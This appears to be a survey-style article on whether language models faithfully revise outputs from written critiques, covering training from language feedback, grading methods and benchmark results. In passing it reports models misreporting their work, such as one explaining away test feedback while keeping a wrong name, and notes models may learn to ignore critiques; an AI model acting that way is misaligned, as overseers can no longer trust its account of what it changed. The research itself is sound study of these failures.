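# Whether language models can faithfully use written critiques to revise their outputs

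## What it means to revise from a written critique

To revise from a written critique, a language model must improve an earlier output by following a comment on it. This is common in everyday use. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined a public collection of about 159,000 ChatGPT queries and found that roughly one in ten asked for some kind of refinement. Developers also use revision to make training data. A person comments on a model's output, a model rewrites it, and the rewritten text becomes a training example. Both uses depend on the rewritten text doing what the comment asked.

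Three texts go in and one comes out. The task, *x*, is whatever the user first asked for, together with any source material, such as an article to summarize. The draft, *y*, is the model's first output. The critique, *c*, is a written comment that tells what is wrong with the draft and sometimes how to fix it. From these a model writes the revision, *y′*, which many papers call a refinement. In symbols, the object of study is the conditional probability

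P(*y′* | *x*, *y*, *c*),

which gives the chance of each possible revision once the task, the draft and the critique are fixed. The person or model that writes the critique is the critic. The model that writes the revision is the reviser, and it need not be the model that wrote the draft.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models to produce a revision from a task, a draft and a critique. One of their examples shows why the reviser needs to see the task. The draft set a story about a king called Steve in a medieval kingdom, and the critique said that the setting was a video game, without naming the game. The revision changed the setting to "a medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft" and kept the remaining sentences almost word for word. The reviser had to find the game's name in the story itself.

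Each change a critic asks for is a separate request. A critique can contain several requests, or none if it only offers praise. Requests are often implicit. *ARIES* (D'Arcy, Ross and colleagues, 2023), a collection of peer reviews matched to the edits that authors then made in their papers, treats a comment as actionable if it "states or implies a specific request" that an edit could address. For example, a reviewer who remarks that a paper uses only one dataset is implicitly asking for a second.

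### One draft, four revisions

Suppose a tenant writes on a housing forum that her flatmate moved out two months before the lease ended and owes £900 in rent. The landlord, who was rude to her on the phone, wants her to pay the whole sum. She asks whether she should pay and then claim the money back. A model summarizes the post in her voice:

> My flatmate left two months before our lease ended and owes rent. The landlord was rude on the phone and wants me to cover it. Should I pay and claim the money back?

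The critique contains two requests: "Say how much he owes. Leave out that the landlord was rude." A reviser can treat them in at least four ways.

| Kind of revision | Text | What became of the requests |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | My flatmate left two months before our lease ended and owes £900 in rent. The landlord wants me to cover it. Should I pay and claim the money back? | Both carried out, everything else intact |
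| Ignoring | My flatmate moved out two months before the end of our lease and still owes rent. The landlord was rude on the phone and wants me to pay. Should I do so and then claim the money back? | Neither carried out, although the wording is new |
| Partial | My flatmate left two months before our lease ended and owes £900 in rent. The landlord was rude on the phone and wants me to cover it. Should I pay and claim the money back? | The sum is there, and so is the rudeness |
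| Over-applied | My flatmate left two months before our lease ended and owes £900 in rent. Should I pay and claim the money back? | Both carried out, but the landlord's demand has gone along with his manners |

The revision that ignores the critique differs from the draft in a dozen places, so it would score as the most responsive of the four if we counted changed words. The over-applied revision is short and clear, and a reader who had not seen the post might well prefer it to the draft, but it no longer includes the reason for the tenant's question. The table leaves out a milder form of partial application, in which the reviser acts on a request too weakly, such as by writing "owes a lot of rent" instead of giving the sum.

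Critics make mistakes, so a faithful revision has to carry out every correct request but not the incorrect ones. If the critic had written "say that he owes £1,200", following the request would have added a false statement to the summary. A high rate of compliance is therefore a good sign only when the critiques are sound. D'Arcy and colleagues compared edits that scientists made after peer review with edits that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, wrote for the same comments. They judged 94% of the model's edits fully compliant with the reviewer, against 68% of the scientists' edits. The scientists sometimes met only the spirit of a comment or argued that the reviewer was wrong.

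### Understanding, doing, and leaving alone

To revise faithfully, a model has to understand what the critic wants, be able to produce it, and leave the rest of the draft unchanged. A model can have one of these abilities without the others.

Understanding a critique is hard mainly because people write critiques for other people. In *CodeReviewQA*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 900 comments that programmers had left on each other's code. One reviewer commented on a line that used a loop to generate a list of Python version numbers. He wrote that he would prefer to see the versions written out, and that the project could perhaps test against 3.11 too. The right revision replaces the loop with five written-out versions, including 3.11, though the reviewer phrased neither change as an instruction. A reviser can also repeat a critique's words without understanding its point. D'Arcy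 and colleagues found that 48% of GPT-4's edits reused the reviewer's own wording, compared with 4% of the human edits.

Lin and colleagues tested comprehension separately from writing. Besides asking each model for the revised code, they asked multiple-choice questions about the type of change the reviewer wanted, the lines it concerned and the revision that would satisfy it. A model got credit for a question only if it chose correctly under every ordering of the options. Qwen2.5-72B, an openly available model, chose the right revision in 97.1% of the easier questions but produced it unaided in only 48.7% of cases, so recognizing what the reviewer meant was not enough to write the revision.

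Understanding a comment and revising code correctly are less closely related than one might expect, in both directions. When a model failed to produce the right code, it had usually also failed at least one comprehension question on the same comment. This happened in about three quarters of cases for the two largest models in that analysis, and in nearly all cases for the smallest. Yet Llama-3.1-70B, the best at writing the revisions, also missed a comprehension question in 49% of the cases where its code was right. Lin and colleagues suspect that the model had memorized some of this public code during training. The scoring is strict on both measures (a correct revision in different words counts as a failure, and one slip among 24 orderings counts as a misunderstanding), so these percentages are better evidence that a model can have one skill without the other than of how often this happens.

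A reviser needs both skill and information to do what the critic asks. In the housing example, the reviser needs the post because the sum appears in neither the draft nor the critique. Peer reviewers routinely ask for things that no reviser could supply from the text alone, such as the results of a new experiment. D'Arcy and colleagues classified 49% of the 85 comments they studied closely as requests of this kind. They told GPT-4 to use placeholders or invent the missing details so that they could examine its edits, but in ordinary use inventing a result would be worse than ignoring the request.

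The remaining ability, restraint, is easy to overlook because critics seldom ask for it. They name the faults and assume the rest will be preserved. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, made this assumption explicit in a small experiment on deleting offensive words. The prompt said the text should "otherwise be unchanged", and only an exact match counted as success. A revision contains a breakage if it no longer meets a requirement that the draft met, as with the lost landlord. Restraint still allows changes to wording the critique didn't mention. The Minecraft revision split one sentence in two to fit its new phrase, and no reader would object. A deletion may even require changes elsewhere, for instance when a later pronoun refers to what was deleted.

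### Guided revision and self-correction

Guided revision uses a critique that comes from outside the reviser or draws on information the reviser lacks, such as the output of a failed software test. In self-correction, the reviser has to find its own errors without outside information. A model that writes itself a critique and then revises from it is still self-correcting, because the critique adds no information the model didn't already have.

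Published papers don't always separate guidance from self-correction. In the survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) divide the typical procedure into an initial response, feedback and refinement. They call the whole procedure self-correction even when the feedback comes from a search engine or a code interpreter, and use "intrinsic" self-correction only for cases without such help. Saunders and colleagues instead distinguish "conditional refinement", which takes a critique as an input, from "direct refinement", which does not. The critique can come from a human or from the model itself, so conditional refinement covers both guidance and self-correction.

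It is important to distinguish critiques by their source because the source affects how we interpret a failure. A model that fails to improve its answer on its own may never have found the error, but that can't explain a failure after a critic has named the error. Lee and colleagues tested both conditions on the same 1,000 problems, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria. Under guidance, the model received a message identifying the criteria its last answer had failed; under self-correction, it received no such information. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4% within five turns of guidance, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the strongest models at self-correction, scored about 31% and gained only 1.8 points over successive turns. Both models date from 2025. Guidance made the task easy because the critiques came from the same checklist used for grading, but the contrast still shows that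 the main difficulty is finding the faults. Lee and colleagues also tested partially guided refinement, in which the model receives some of the criteria and has to infer the rest. This is probably closer to ordinary use, where a user mentions only the most annoying fault.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reported that the models of its day did not improve their answers to reasoning problems without external feedback. That result concerns self-correction and leaves open how well a model uses a critique that someone else supplies.

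### From critiques to training data

Interest in faithful revision grew partly out of dissatisfaction with how developers teach models what people want. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two outputs, such as summaries, and mark the better one, and training makes outputs like it more likely. The mark doesn't show whether the rejected summary was inaccurate, rambling or just missing one important fact, which a critique could explain in a dozen words.

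A critique is awkward to train on, however. Fine-tuning adjusts a model so that it gives higher probability to example texts, and for that it needs finished examples. "Say how much he owes" is not a summary. Something has to turn the comment into a corrected text, and Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, gave that job to a language model. Their 2023 paper extended the procedure and named it imitation learning from language feedback. It starts from a draft and a human critique and has three steps:

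1. The reviser receives the task, the draft and the critique and writes several candidate revisions, 20 per draft in the 2022 experiments on summaries and five in those of 2023.
2. A scoring function selects the candidate that best incorporates the critique. In 2022 this was the candidate whose numerical representation lay closest to that of the critique. In 2023 the researchers instead put five differently worded yes-or-no questions about each candidate to a language model and took the candidate with the highest average probability of "yes".
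3. Fine-tuning trains a model on the task paired with the selected revision. The draft and the critique drop out.

In the notation above, the last step raises log P(*y′* | *x*), which is not conditioned on *y* or *c*. The developers omit both because users want a good summary at the first attempt, so the model has to learn to write what it would otherwise have written only after correction. The developers can then collect critiques of the improved model's drafts and repeat the cycle.

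Annotators in the 2023 study took about 62 seconds on average to compare two summaries, 183 seconds to write a critique and 196 seconds to write an ideal summary. For texts this short, writing a critique saved almost no time over writing the summary. The argument that critiques save human effort therefore has to rest on longer or harder tasks, where spotting a fault takes much less effort than producing a good answer.

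The critic's judgement reaches the trained model only through the selected revision, so the result depends on the reviser. Suppose the four revisions of the housing summary were used as training examples. The faithful revision would teach the model to include sums of money and omit incidental rudeness. The revision that ignores the critique would teach it to write much as it did before, strengthening the habit the critic complained of. The partial revision would teach it to include sums of money but also to keep the rudeness. The over-applied revision would teach it to leave out who is demanding the money. Because the training pairs don't include the critique, nothing in them marks these errors.

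The selection step removes some bad revisions, but it has no minimum standard, so when all five candidates miss the point, one of them still enters the training set. In the 2023 experiments, the same model also wrote the drafts, revised them and judged the revisions, so it could misread a critique when revising and repeat the mistake when judging. Crowd workers found that 57.4% of the revisions selected this way carried out the most important point of the critique. The others were not necessarily bad summaries. A model can improve by training on them if they are better than its drafts for unrelated reasons, but it does not learn from them to make the changes the critic asked for.

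Later work can penalize a revision that misapplies its critique. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, also train a model to produce its post-critique answer from the original prompt alone, and they treat the earlier select-and-fine-tune approach as a special case that learns only from successful revisions. Their method gives each revision a numerical reward and subtracts the average reward of the model's first attempts, so a revision that scores below that average becomes less likely instead of going unused. This catches bad revisions where a reliable reward exists, as in mathematics with known answers, but not unfaithful revisions that happen to score well. Song and colleagues point out that the usual objective for multi-turn training, which adds up the rewards of successive answers, would remain well defined if one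 replaced every critique with meaningless tokens, and that a model trained on it might learn to ignore the critiques.

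## How to tell whether a revision followed its critique

A better score after revision doesn't prove that the model used the critique, because the model may have rewritten the text and happened to improve it. To tell the difference, researchers can compare the revision with a known target, check whether the model carried out each request, mark the whole output against a checklist, run tests on it, or ask a judge which of two texts is better.

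### Matching a known target

When only one revision is right, the grader can compare the model's text with it and count any difference as a failure. Scheurer and colleagues did this for deletions of offensive words, and Lin and colleagues did it for revised code. *Feedback Friction* (2025), which studied critiques written with access to the right answer, could also score revisions against that answer. In a text edit, exact match tests both parts of faithfulness, because either a missed request or a stray change breaks the match. But it doesn't work when several revisions would be acceptable, as with the tenant's summary. It also can't distinguish a near miss from a revision that ignored the critique, since both score zero.

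When a critique asks for a specific length, a program can check exactly whether the revision complied, even though many different wordings would satisfy the request. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to revise a text to a given number of words while keeping certain phrases. After each attempt, a program reported the current length, the required length and any missing phrases. The same program graded the result, so the feedback was always correct and complete. Any failure could therefore only come from the reviser.

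This setup lets us measure how a revision misapplies a critique. If a draft has 120 words and the target is 100, the requested change is −20. A revision of 100 words applies the request exactly, one of 112 words cuts too little, one of 85 words cuts too much, and one that still has 120 words doesn't apply it at all. Jiang and colleagues found that one model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, typically didn't act on small requests. Its median change in length was zero across the tested requests from ten words fewer to twenty words more.

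They also dealt with a confound that affects every measure in this field. A model that writes good drafts has less left to fix, so its final score mixes drafting skill with revising skill. When they gave different models the same drafts, Llama 3.1 8B still succeeded 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points more often than the three models they paired it with, so the gap came from revising. However, an instruction like "delete 20 words" needs almost no interpretation, so such tasks test whether a model can do what a critic wants but barely test whether it can work out what that is.

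### Checking requests one at a time

For ordinary prose, a grader can split the critique into separate requests and decide whether the revision carries out each one. *LLM-REVal* (2025) describes such a check on 22 papers that language models had written and then revised after review. GPT-5 sorted the reviewers' comments into those that came up again in the reviews of the revised papers and those that did not. A comment can disappear because the revision solved the problem or because the new reviewer failed to raise it. For the 117 comments that disappeared, two of the researchers therefore compared the relevant paragraphs before and after revision and independently judged whether the issue had been addressed.

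Another 133 issues came up in both rounds, and 56 of them needed practical work such as new baseline comparisons. A grader should report such requests separately instead of counting them as ignored.

A yes-or-no judgement also cannot record that a revision made the requested change but did not take it far enough. Adding a "partly" category solves this, but graders then disagree about where "partly" begins.

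The more serious gap is that this method checks only the parts of the output that the critique mentions. The housing summary that over-applied its critique would score two out of two, even though it dropped the landlord's demand.

### Checklists and a worked example

A checklist, such as RefineBench's yes-or-no criteria, covers everything the output should satisfy, whether or not the critic mentioned it. The grader marks the draft and the revision against the same list to see whether the revision kept, broke, fixed or missed each requirement. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) uses such a before-and-after table to score revised code and revised reports.

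Suppose a school wants a letter to parents about a museum trip and lists ten things the letter must contain. The model's draft has six of them: the date, the destination, the price, the departure time, the return time and a teacher's phone number. The critique correctly names the other four: the packed lunch, the payment deadline, the consent form and the refund policy. In its revision, the model adds the lunch, the deadline and the form, but it leaves out the refund policy and, while rearranging the timetable, drops the return time.

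| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requests carried out | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Requirements preserved | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Requirements met in total | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Strict success (all ten met) | 8 of 10 | Fail |

The total rose from six to eight, but it doesn't show that the revision lost the return time. A more cautious revision that added two of the missing items and broke nothing would also reach eight out of ten, with only 50% of the requests carried out but 100% of the existing items preserved. Both rates are needed, because a reviser that returns the draft unchanged preserves everything, while one that rewrites the letter from scratch may well carry out every request.

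Bui therefore reports the two together, as balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share preserved + share fixed) / 2

The revised letter scores (0.83 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.79, the cautious revision 0.75 and the untouched draft 0.50. (Bui defines the share preserved for a harsher case, in which a user wrongly complains about something the work already gets right, but the arithmetic carries over.) A companion formula attaches a cost to each kind of error:

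expected cost = (cost of breaking × share broken + cost of missing × share missed) / 2

If both errors have a weight of 1, the revised letter has a lower combined error score than the cautious one, 0.21 against 0.25. If breaking something is three times as bad as missing something, the revised letter has the higher score, 0.38 against 0.25. For parents waiting at the school gate, the return time may well matter more than the refund policy. No formula determines the weights, so a researcher who publishes only a combined score has chosen them for the reader.

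A checklist measures only the requirements it lists. If the ten items don't include a friendly tone, the reviser can turn a warm letter into a stiff one without lowering the score. The checklist also doesn't show why a requirement went from failed to met, because the model might have fixed it without the critique.

### Why several requests are much harder than one

Strict success becomes rare quickly as the number of requests grows. If a model carries out each request with probability *p*, and success on one request has no bearing on success on another, then the probability of carrying out all *k* of them is *p* multiplied by itself *k* times:

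P(all *k* carried out) = *p*ᵏ

A model that handles each request with probability *p* = 0.9, independently of the others, would fully complete a five-request critique about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). With ten requests, the figure falls to 35%.

Independence between failures is a strong assumption, and the best evidence on it comes from writing tasks without a draft. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models one to twelve formal constraints at a time, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. Failures on different constraints were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067. With eight constraints, the models met each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time.

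The simple formula does not reproduce that last figure, since 0.41⁸ is less than 0.1%. The two differ because the averages pool strong and weak models. If one model met each constraint 80% of the time and another never did, their average would be 40%, but about 8% of their combined responses would meet all eight constraints, all from the stronger model. The formula therefore has to be applied to each model separately.

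Revisers also become less reliable on each request as the number of requests grows. Vasileva found that each added constraint cut the average pass rate to about 92% of its previous level. If a reviser that fulfills a single request 90% of the time declined at that rate, it would fulfill each of five requests about 65% of the time. It would fulfill all five about 12% of the time, compared with 59% if its reliability on each had stayed at 90%. Revisers may do better because the draft already meets many requirements. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reviews other studies that found a similar decline for instructions in general, including one that put up to 500 keyword rules in a single prompt.

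Some requests also interfere with each other. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) lists pairs of instructions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 always followed separately but never together. The list excludes pairs that contradict each other logically. Critiques often contain such pairs, as when an editor asks for more figures and a shorter text. For these, multiplying the separate success rates greatly overestimates how often the model will follow both instructions.

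### Tests

When software can check the output, graders don't need to rely on their own judgement. They can run revised code, or have a program try to use a revised website. Tests are easy to run and give the same result every time, but they cover only what their author thought to check.

*Beyond Compilation* (2026) measured how much this matters when translating mathematical statements into Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check. Feedback from Lean raised the number of translations that compiled, meaning that Lean accepted them as well formed, from 54 to 203. The number that also kept the original meaning rose only from 45 to 127. Of the 49.3-percentage-point gain in compilation, 22.1 points came from translations that compiled but failed the check on meaning. Judging by compilation alone would therefore make the feedback look nearly twice as effective as it was.

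Tests can also miss a revision's benefits. In *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026), a software agent attempted 100 tasks on 37 websites before and after revision. In one set of websites, critiques raised task completion from 81% to at most 86%. In another, where completion was already 94%, the reported changes ranged from −1 to +3 points. With 100 tasks, these differences amount to a few tasks gained or lost. They also don't measure whether the revisions did what the critics asked. If a critic complained of cramped text but the agent could already finish its task, fixing the text would not raise the completion rate.

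### Comparing revision with fresh attempts

Every measure so far can count a lucky improvement as an effect of the critique. Language models produce a different output each time, so a second try often succeeds where the first failed. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem in a set on any one attempt, its chance of solving a given problem at least once in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If the same model reaches 85% after four rounds of critique, the critiques have contributed very little. The proper baseline is the same number of fresh attempts, made without any draft or critique.

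Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, made this comparison systematically. The established measure for fresh attempts is Pass@K, the chance that at least one of *K* independent attempts succeeds. They defined Seq@K as the same chance when the model receives feedback after every failure:

Pass@K = (1/*N*) Σᵢ E[max over *t* of *V*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ,ₜ)], each *y*ᵢ,ₜ drawn from π(· | *x*ᵢ)

Seq@K = (1/*N*) Σᵢ E[max over *t* of *V*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ,ₜ)], each *y*ᵢ,ₜ drawn from π(· | *x*ᵢ, *H*ᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

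*N* is the number of tasks, *x*ᵢ is one task, and *y*ᵢ,ₜ is the model's attempt number *t* at it, for *t* from 1 to *K*. The grader *V*ᵢ returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so the maximum is 1 if any attempt passes. E is the average over the randomness in the model's outputs, and π is the model's distribution over outputs given what is to the right of the bar. The only difference between the formulas is *H*ᵢ,ₜ₋₁, the history of earlier attempts and the feedback on each. Under Seq@K, the exchange stops at the first success.

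A Seq@K score is hard to interpret without knowing what the feedback contained. Yen and colleagues used three kinds: a bare notice of failure, the grader's own output (such as failed tests or a verdict on each requirement), and a critique written by a language model. They tested 16 models on seven benchmarks covering instruction following, reasoning from supplied documents, applying systems of rules, medical questions, research reports and two sets of programming problems.

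#### Is using feedback a separate skill?

Models that did well with fresh attempts (Pass@5) also tended to do well with feedback (Seq@5). The correlation was 0.68 across 26 combinations of model and benchmark, excluding the programming tasks. Much of this correlation comes from the first attempt, which is the same task under both measures. Yen and colleagues therefore subtracted the first-attempt score and compared the gains from attempts two to five. The correlation between these gains was −0.08, so how much a model improved with extra fresh attempts did not predict how much it improved with feedback.

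That result needs some caution. The 95% interval runs from −0.47 to 0.31, so a moderate relationship in either direction is possible. Eleven of the 26 combinations gained nothing from fresh attempts, which left little variation to compare with the gains from feedback. For each combination, the researchers also used the feedback setup that had scored best on those same tasks, which inflates Seq@5.

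The programming results support the idea of a separate skill more clearly. On HumanEval Pro, four models scored within 10.8 points of each other after five fresh attempts. When they saw details of the failed tests, the gap grew to 51.7 points, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 97.5% and Qwen3 Coder Flash at 45.8%. On the instruction-following benchmark, the gap shrank instead, from 33.3 points to 6.7. The feedback there included the grader's verdict on every requirement, and nearly all the models scored close to the maximum.

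The choice of measure matters in practice. In a simulation, the researchers picked the best of the four programming models on ten trial tasks, then used it with feedback on new tasks. On HumanEval Pro, picking by results from five fresh attempts led to a later success rate of 70.8%, while picking by results from three attempts with feedback led to 96.8%, and the trial cost less.

#### What the revisions did with the feedback

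A failed revision may have ignored its feedback, or it may have followed the feedback and fallen short elsewhere. Success rates don't distinguish these cases, so Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label 842 revisions. The labelling model listed each change the feedback requested, set aside invalid requests, and recorded whether the revision met each remaining request fully, partly or not at all, with a quotation as evidence. It was not shown which model had written the revision or whether the revision had passed.

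By these labels, 22% of revisions satisfied none of the requests, 34% satisfied some at least in part, and 44% satisfied all of them. No person labelled this sample. Claude Sonnet independently labelled 165 of the revisions and chose the same category for 80% of them, which gives a kappa of 0.73 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). Kappa was lower, at 0.53, on tasks that required reasoning from supplied documents. The two labelling models come from the same company and may make the same mistakes, and three of the tested models were also Claude models, so the percentages are best read as estimates.

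Some failures can be found without labelling, by checking whether the revision is identical to the attempt that just failed. In the programming tasks, this was true of 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions and 6% of DeepSeek V3.2's, but none of Sonnet 4.6's or Gemini 3 Flash's. Other failures require reading the revision. In one case, the tests called a function by a name that the task hadn't mentioned but the feedback showed. In its fourth attempt, Qwen3 Coder Flash noted the mismatch, attributed it to a copying error in the task, and kept the old name. A grader who relied on the model's explanation would have marked the feedback as understood, so graders have to read the revision itself.

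Other revisions changed a lot without fixing the problem the critique identified. One task instructed GPT-5.2 to advise on side jobs and decline questions on other subjects. When a user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, the model answered, then received feedback that it should have declined. It failed the same criterion five times in a row. Each revision still argued about painting and merely recommended a different side job, from painting at live events to pet portraits to commissions.

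Revisions that satisfied all the feedback often still failed because they broke something else. GPT-5.2's review of a podcast for ethical problems had to meet 18 requirements. The first attempt failed requirements 4, 8, 11 and 16. The second failed 8, 11 and 16, the third failed 4 and 16, the fourth failed only 4, and the fifth failed only 11. The number of failures fell from four to one, but the model broke requirements 4 and 11 again after fixing them, and the review never passed.

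#### How much of the repair comes from the critique

For the document-reasoning tasks, Yen and colleagues took the requirements that a model's first attempt failed and counted how many its best attempt met. They did this for five models, on 30 tasks each, under four conditions.

| What the model received after a failure | Failed requirements repaired | Met requirements broken |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempts) | 36.5% | 2.2% |
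| A notice that it had failed | 34.4% | 1.8% |
| A critique from a critic without the grading criteria | 36.8% | 2.9% |
| A critique from a critic with the grading criteria | 73.8% | 2.1% |

Ordinary critiques repaired more than a third of all faults, but this was no more than starting over repaired (top row). Critics who knew the grading criteria doubled the rate, so about half of their repairs can be credited to the critique, and fresh attempts would have made the other half anyway. Such critics resemble a user who knows exactly what she wants. An outside reviewer who has to guess her priorities is in a weaker position.

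The breakage rates in the table apply to each requirement separately, so even a low rate can affect many drafts. At 2.1%, a draft that met 14 requirements would lose at least one of them about a quarter of the time if breakages were independent. The table also covers only the best attempt at each task, so it leaves out breakages like those in the middle of the podcast review.

### Asking a judge which text is better

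Comparing a revision with fresh attempts controls for luck, but fresh attempts are made without the draft. A closer comparison is to have the model revise the same draft twice, once with the comment and once without, and attribute only the difference to the comment. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, made this comparison and then asked a model judge which revision was better. The judge's answers often contradicted the record of which revision had fixed the fault.

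The researchers needed drafts with known faults, so they took answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly on programming and mathematics, and had Gemini 3 Flash turn each into four drafts with one error apiece. The model reversed a cause and its effect, deleted a crucial detail, swapped in a wrong name or number, or inverted a logical condition. For example, a command to delete inactive users from a database lost the condition "inactive", so it would delete every user. Each of the 2,000 faulty drafts came with a short simulated user comment on how to fix it. Annotators checked 64 of the drafts and confirmed that 92% were wrong. The researchers also took 1,000 comments from real conversations, after filtering out those that expressed only a personal preference.

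The large reviser was Gemini 3 Flash and the small one was Qwen3-8B. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was given the comment and classified each revision as resolving the issue or not.

| Drafts | Reviser | Resolved without the comment | Resolved with the comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors | Small | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real user comments | Large | 70% | 89% |
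| Real user comments | Small | 26% | 53% |

(For the small reviser on planted errors, the paper's text gives 42.7% and 77.9% instead, a slightly larger gain.) The comments helped in every case. But the large reviser fixed most planted errors without being told about them, so its 95.6% is mainly evidence that it can find errors.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the two revisions, this time without access to the comment. For the large reviser on planted errors, it chose the revision made without the comment in 37.8% of cases and the one made with it in 27.2%, and rated the rest as ties. On real conversations, it chose the revision made without the comment more often for both revisers, by 55.4% to 32.5% for the large one and 51.8% to 35.0% for the small one.

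A judge may reasonably prefer the revision made without a comment if both revisions fixed the error and that one reads better. So Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked only at cases where the revision made with the comment had resolved the issue and the other had not. On planted errors, the judge chose the corrected text in 80.8% of cases for the small reviser but only 54.6% for the large one. On real conversations, the figures were 54% and 34%, so for the large reviser the judge usually picked the text that still had the fault.

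The judge could recognize the errors when little else differed. Given an original answer and a nearly identical copy with a planted error, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. Two full revisions differ in many ways, so an error is easy to miss. Revisions made with a comment contained more changes of substance, while those made without one contained more changes of tone, length and layout. The researchers conclude that the judge gives too much weight to polish.

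They also suggest that models are bad at judging errors they cannot fix themselves. Gemini 3 Flash, judging the small reviser's texts, chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it had been able to fix the same error unaided, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed the comment. This gap fits the suggestion, but it would also appear if some errors were harder for any reader to notice.

A preference judge is therefore a poor way to measure whether a revision followed its critique. A developer who used one to choose training examples would often discard the revision that had done what the user asked. Showing the judge the comment and asking whether the revision resolves it works better, at least where the comment contains the fix. Hand labels, apparently compared with the model's verdicts, gave a kappa of 0.81 on planted errors but only 0.24 on real conversations. Real users often write only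 "that's wrong", which gives a person or a model little to check a revision against. The labels may therefore be wrong for some of the real conversations in which the preference judge seemed to pick the faulty text, so the 54.6% on planted errors is the firmer evidence of its bias.

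## Which models can act on a critique: size, instruction tuning and reasoning training

Early experiments suggested that only very large language models could act on a critique. Scheurer and colleagues reached this view in 2022 after testing how well models of different sizes deleted offensive words from a sentence. In later tests, some much smaller models followed critiques well, and results varied greatly among models of similar size, so training matters too.

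### Deleting words from a sentence

Scheurer and colleagues built each sentence from the phrase "nice person" and one to ten insults chosen at random from a list of 25. The prompt contained the sentence, an instruction to remove one to three specific words, and the start of the corrected version for the model to complete. In their example, the model had to remove "jerk" from "You are such a jerk, and a nice person, and an idiot". They counted an output as correct only if it exactly matched a prepared target.

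The researchers tested four sizes of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and four versions that OpenAI had instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow written instructions. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. OpenAI had not disclosed the sizes of all these models, so the sizes of the smaller ones are outside estimates.

| Parameters | GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned version |
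|---|---|---|
| About 350 million | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| About 1.3 billion | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| About 6.7 billion | 8.2% | 6.0% |
| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.8% |

These results are from 2023 and differ only slightly from those of 2022. The two smallest models almost never complied. The largest did far better but still failed more than 60% of the time, even though the request needed no interpretation. Scheurer and colleagues therefore used only 175-billion-parameter models in their later experiments on summaries.

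That was a sensible choice, but the table is weak evidence that the ability appears suddenly at a certain size. Exact matching gives no credit for getting most of a sentence right. Suppose a sentence needs ten correct decisions about whether to keep or delete a word. A model that makes each decision correctly 78% of the time would get about 8% of sentences exactly right, and a model that is correct 91% of the time would get about 39%. These figures are close to the scores of the two largest GPT-3 models, so a moderate improvement on each word could produce the jump in the table.

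The prompt told the model to change only the named word, but the target for the "jerk" example also dropped the comma before "and an idiot". A model that followed the prompt literally would have failed that example, so the scores may understate how often models deleted the right words.

### RefineBench

RefineBench (Lee et al., November 2025) is a much harder test. Its 1,000 problems come from the California bar exam, essay exams from several South Korean universities, mathematics and statistics problems from Stanford, and Humanity's Last Exam, which contains very difficult questions from many fields. About half the problems are in mathematics or statistics. Language models drafted most of the checklists from reference answers, and the researchers corrected them. Experts with doctorates reviewed 854 checklist items and judged 96.1% appropriate.

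GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, marks every answer against the problem's checklist. In the guided setting, the researchers' software then rewrites each failed question as a request, so that "Does the response accurately…?" becomes "The response should accurately…". Each model gives five answers, which allows four revisions. For the main score, a problem counts as solved only if the answer meets the whole checklist. Unless otherwise stated, the RefineBench percentages below are the share of problems solved at the fifth answer.

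Models solve many more problems with more rounds of revision. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the 34 models when given guidance, solved 18.7% of the problems on its first attempt, 81.7% after one revision and 98.4% after four. Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta, solved 4.7%, 43.2% and 69.7% at the same stages. For a user who comments only once, the figures after one revision are the relevant ones.

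GPT-4.1 both supplied the critiques and judged the revisions, so a high score means that a model's revisions met GPT-4.1's standards. GPT-4.1 agreed with human experts on 90% of judgements about single items. If its errors were independent, it would mark every item on a ten-item checklist correctly only about 35% of the time. Small differences in score between the top models are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

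#### What the models gained from knowing the criteria

The models improved very little when they received no critique, only an invitation to refine the answer or declare it finished. Their scores changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 percentage points from the first answer to the fifth. GPT-5 finished second to Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 29.1%. The sampling error of a single score in this range is over one point, so many of the changes could be noise.

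Some models did better in particular subjects, such as law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. The strict score understates some losses. Llama 4 Maverick's first answers met 47.3% of checklist items on average, but its fifth answers met only 37.5%. Its strict score fell by just 1.8 points because few of its first answers had been complete.

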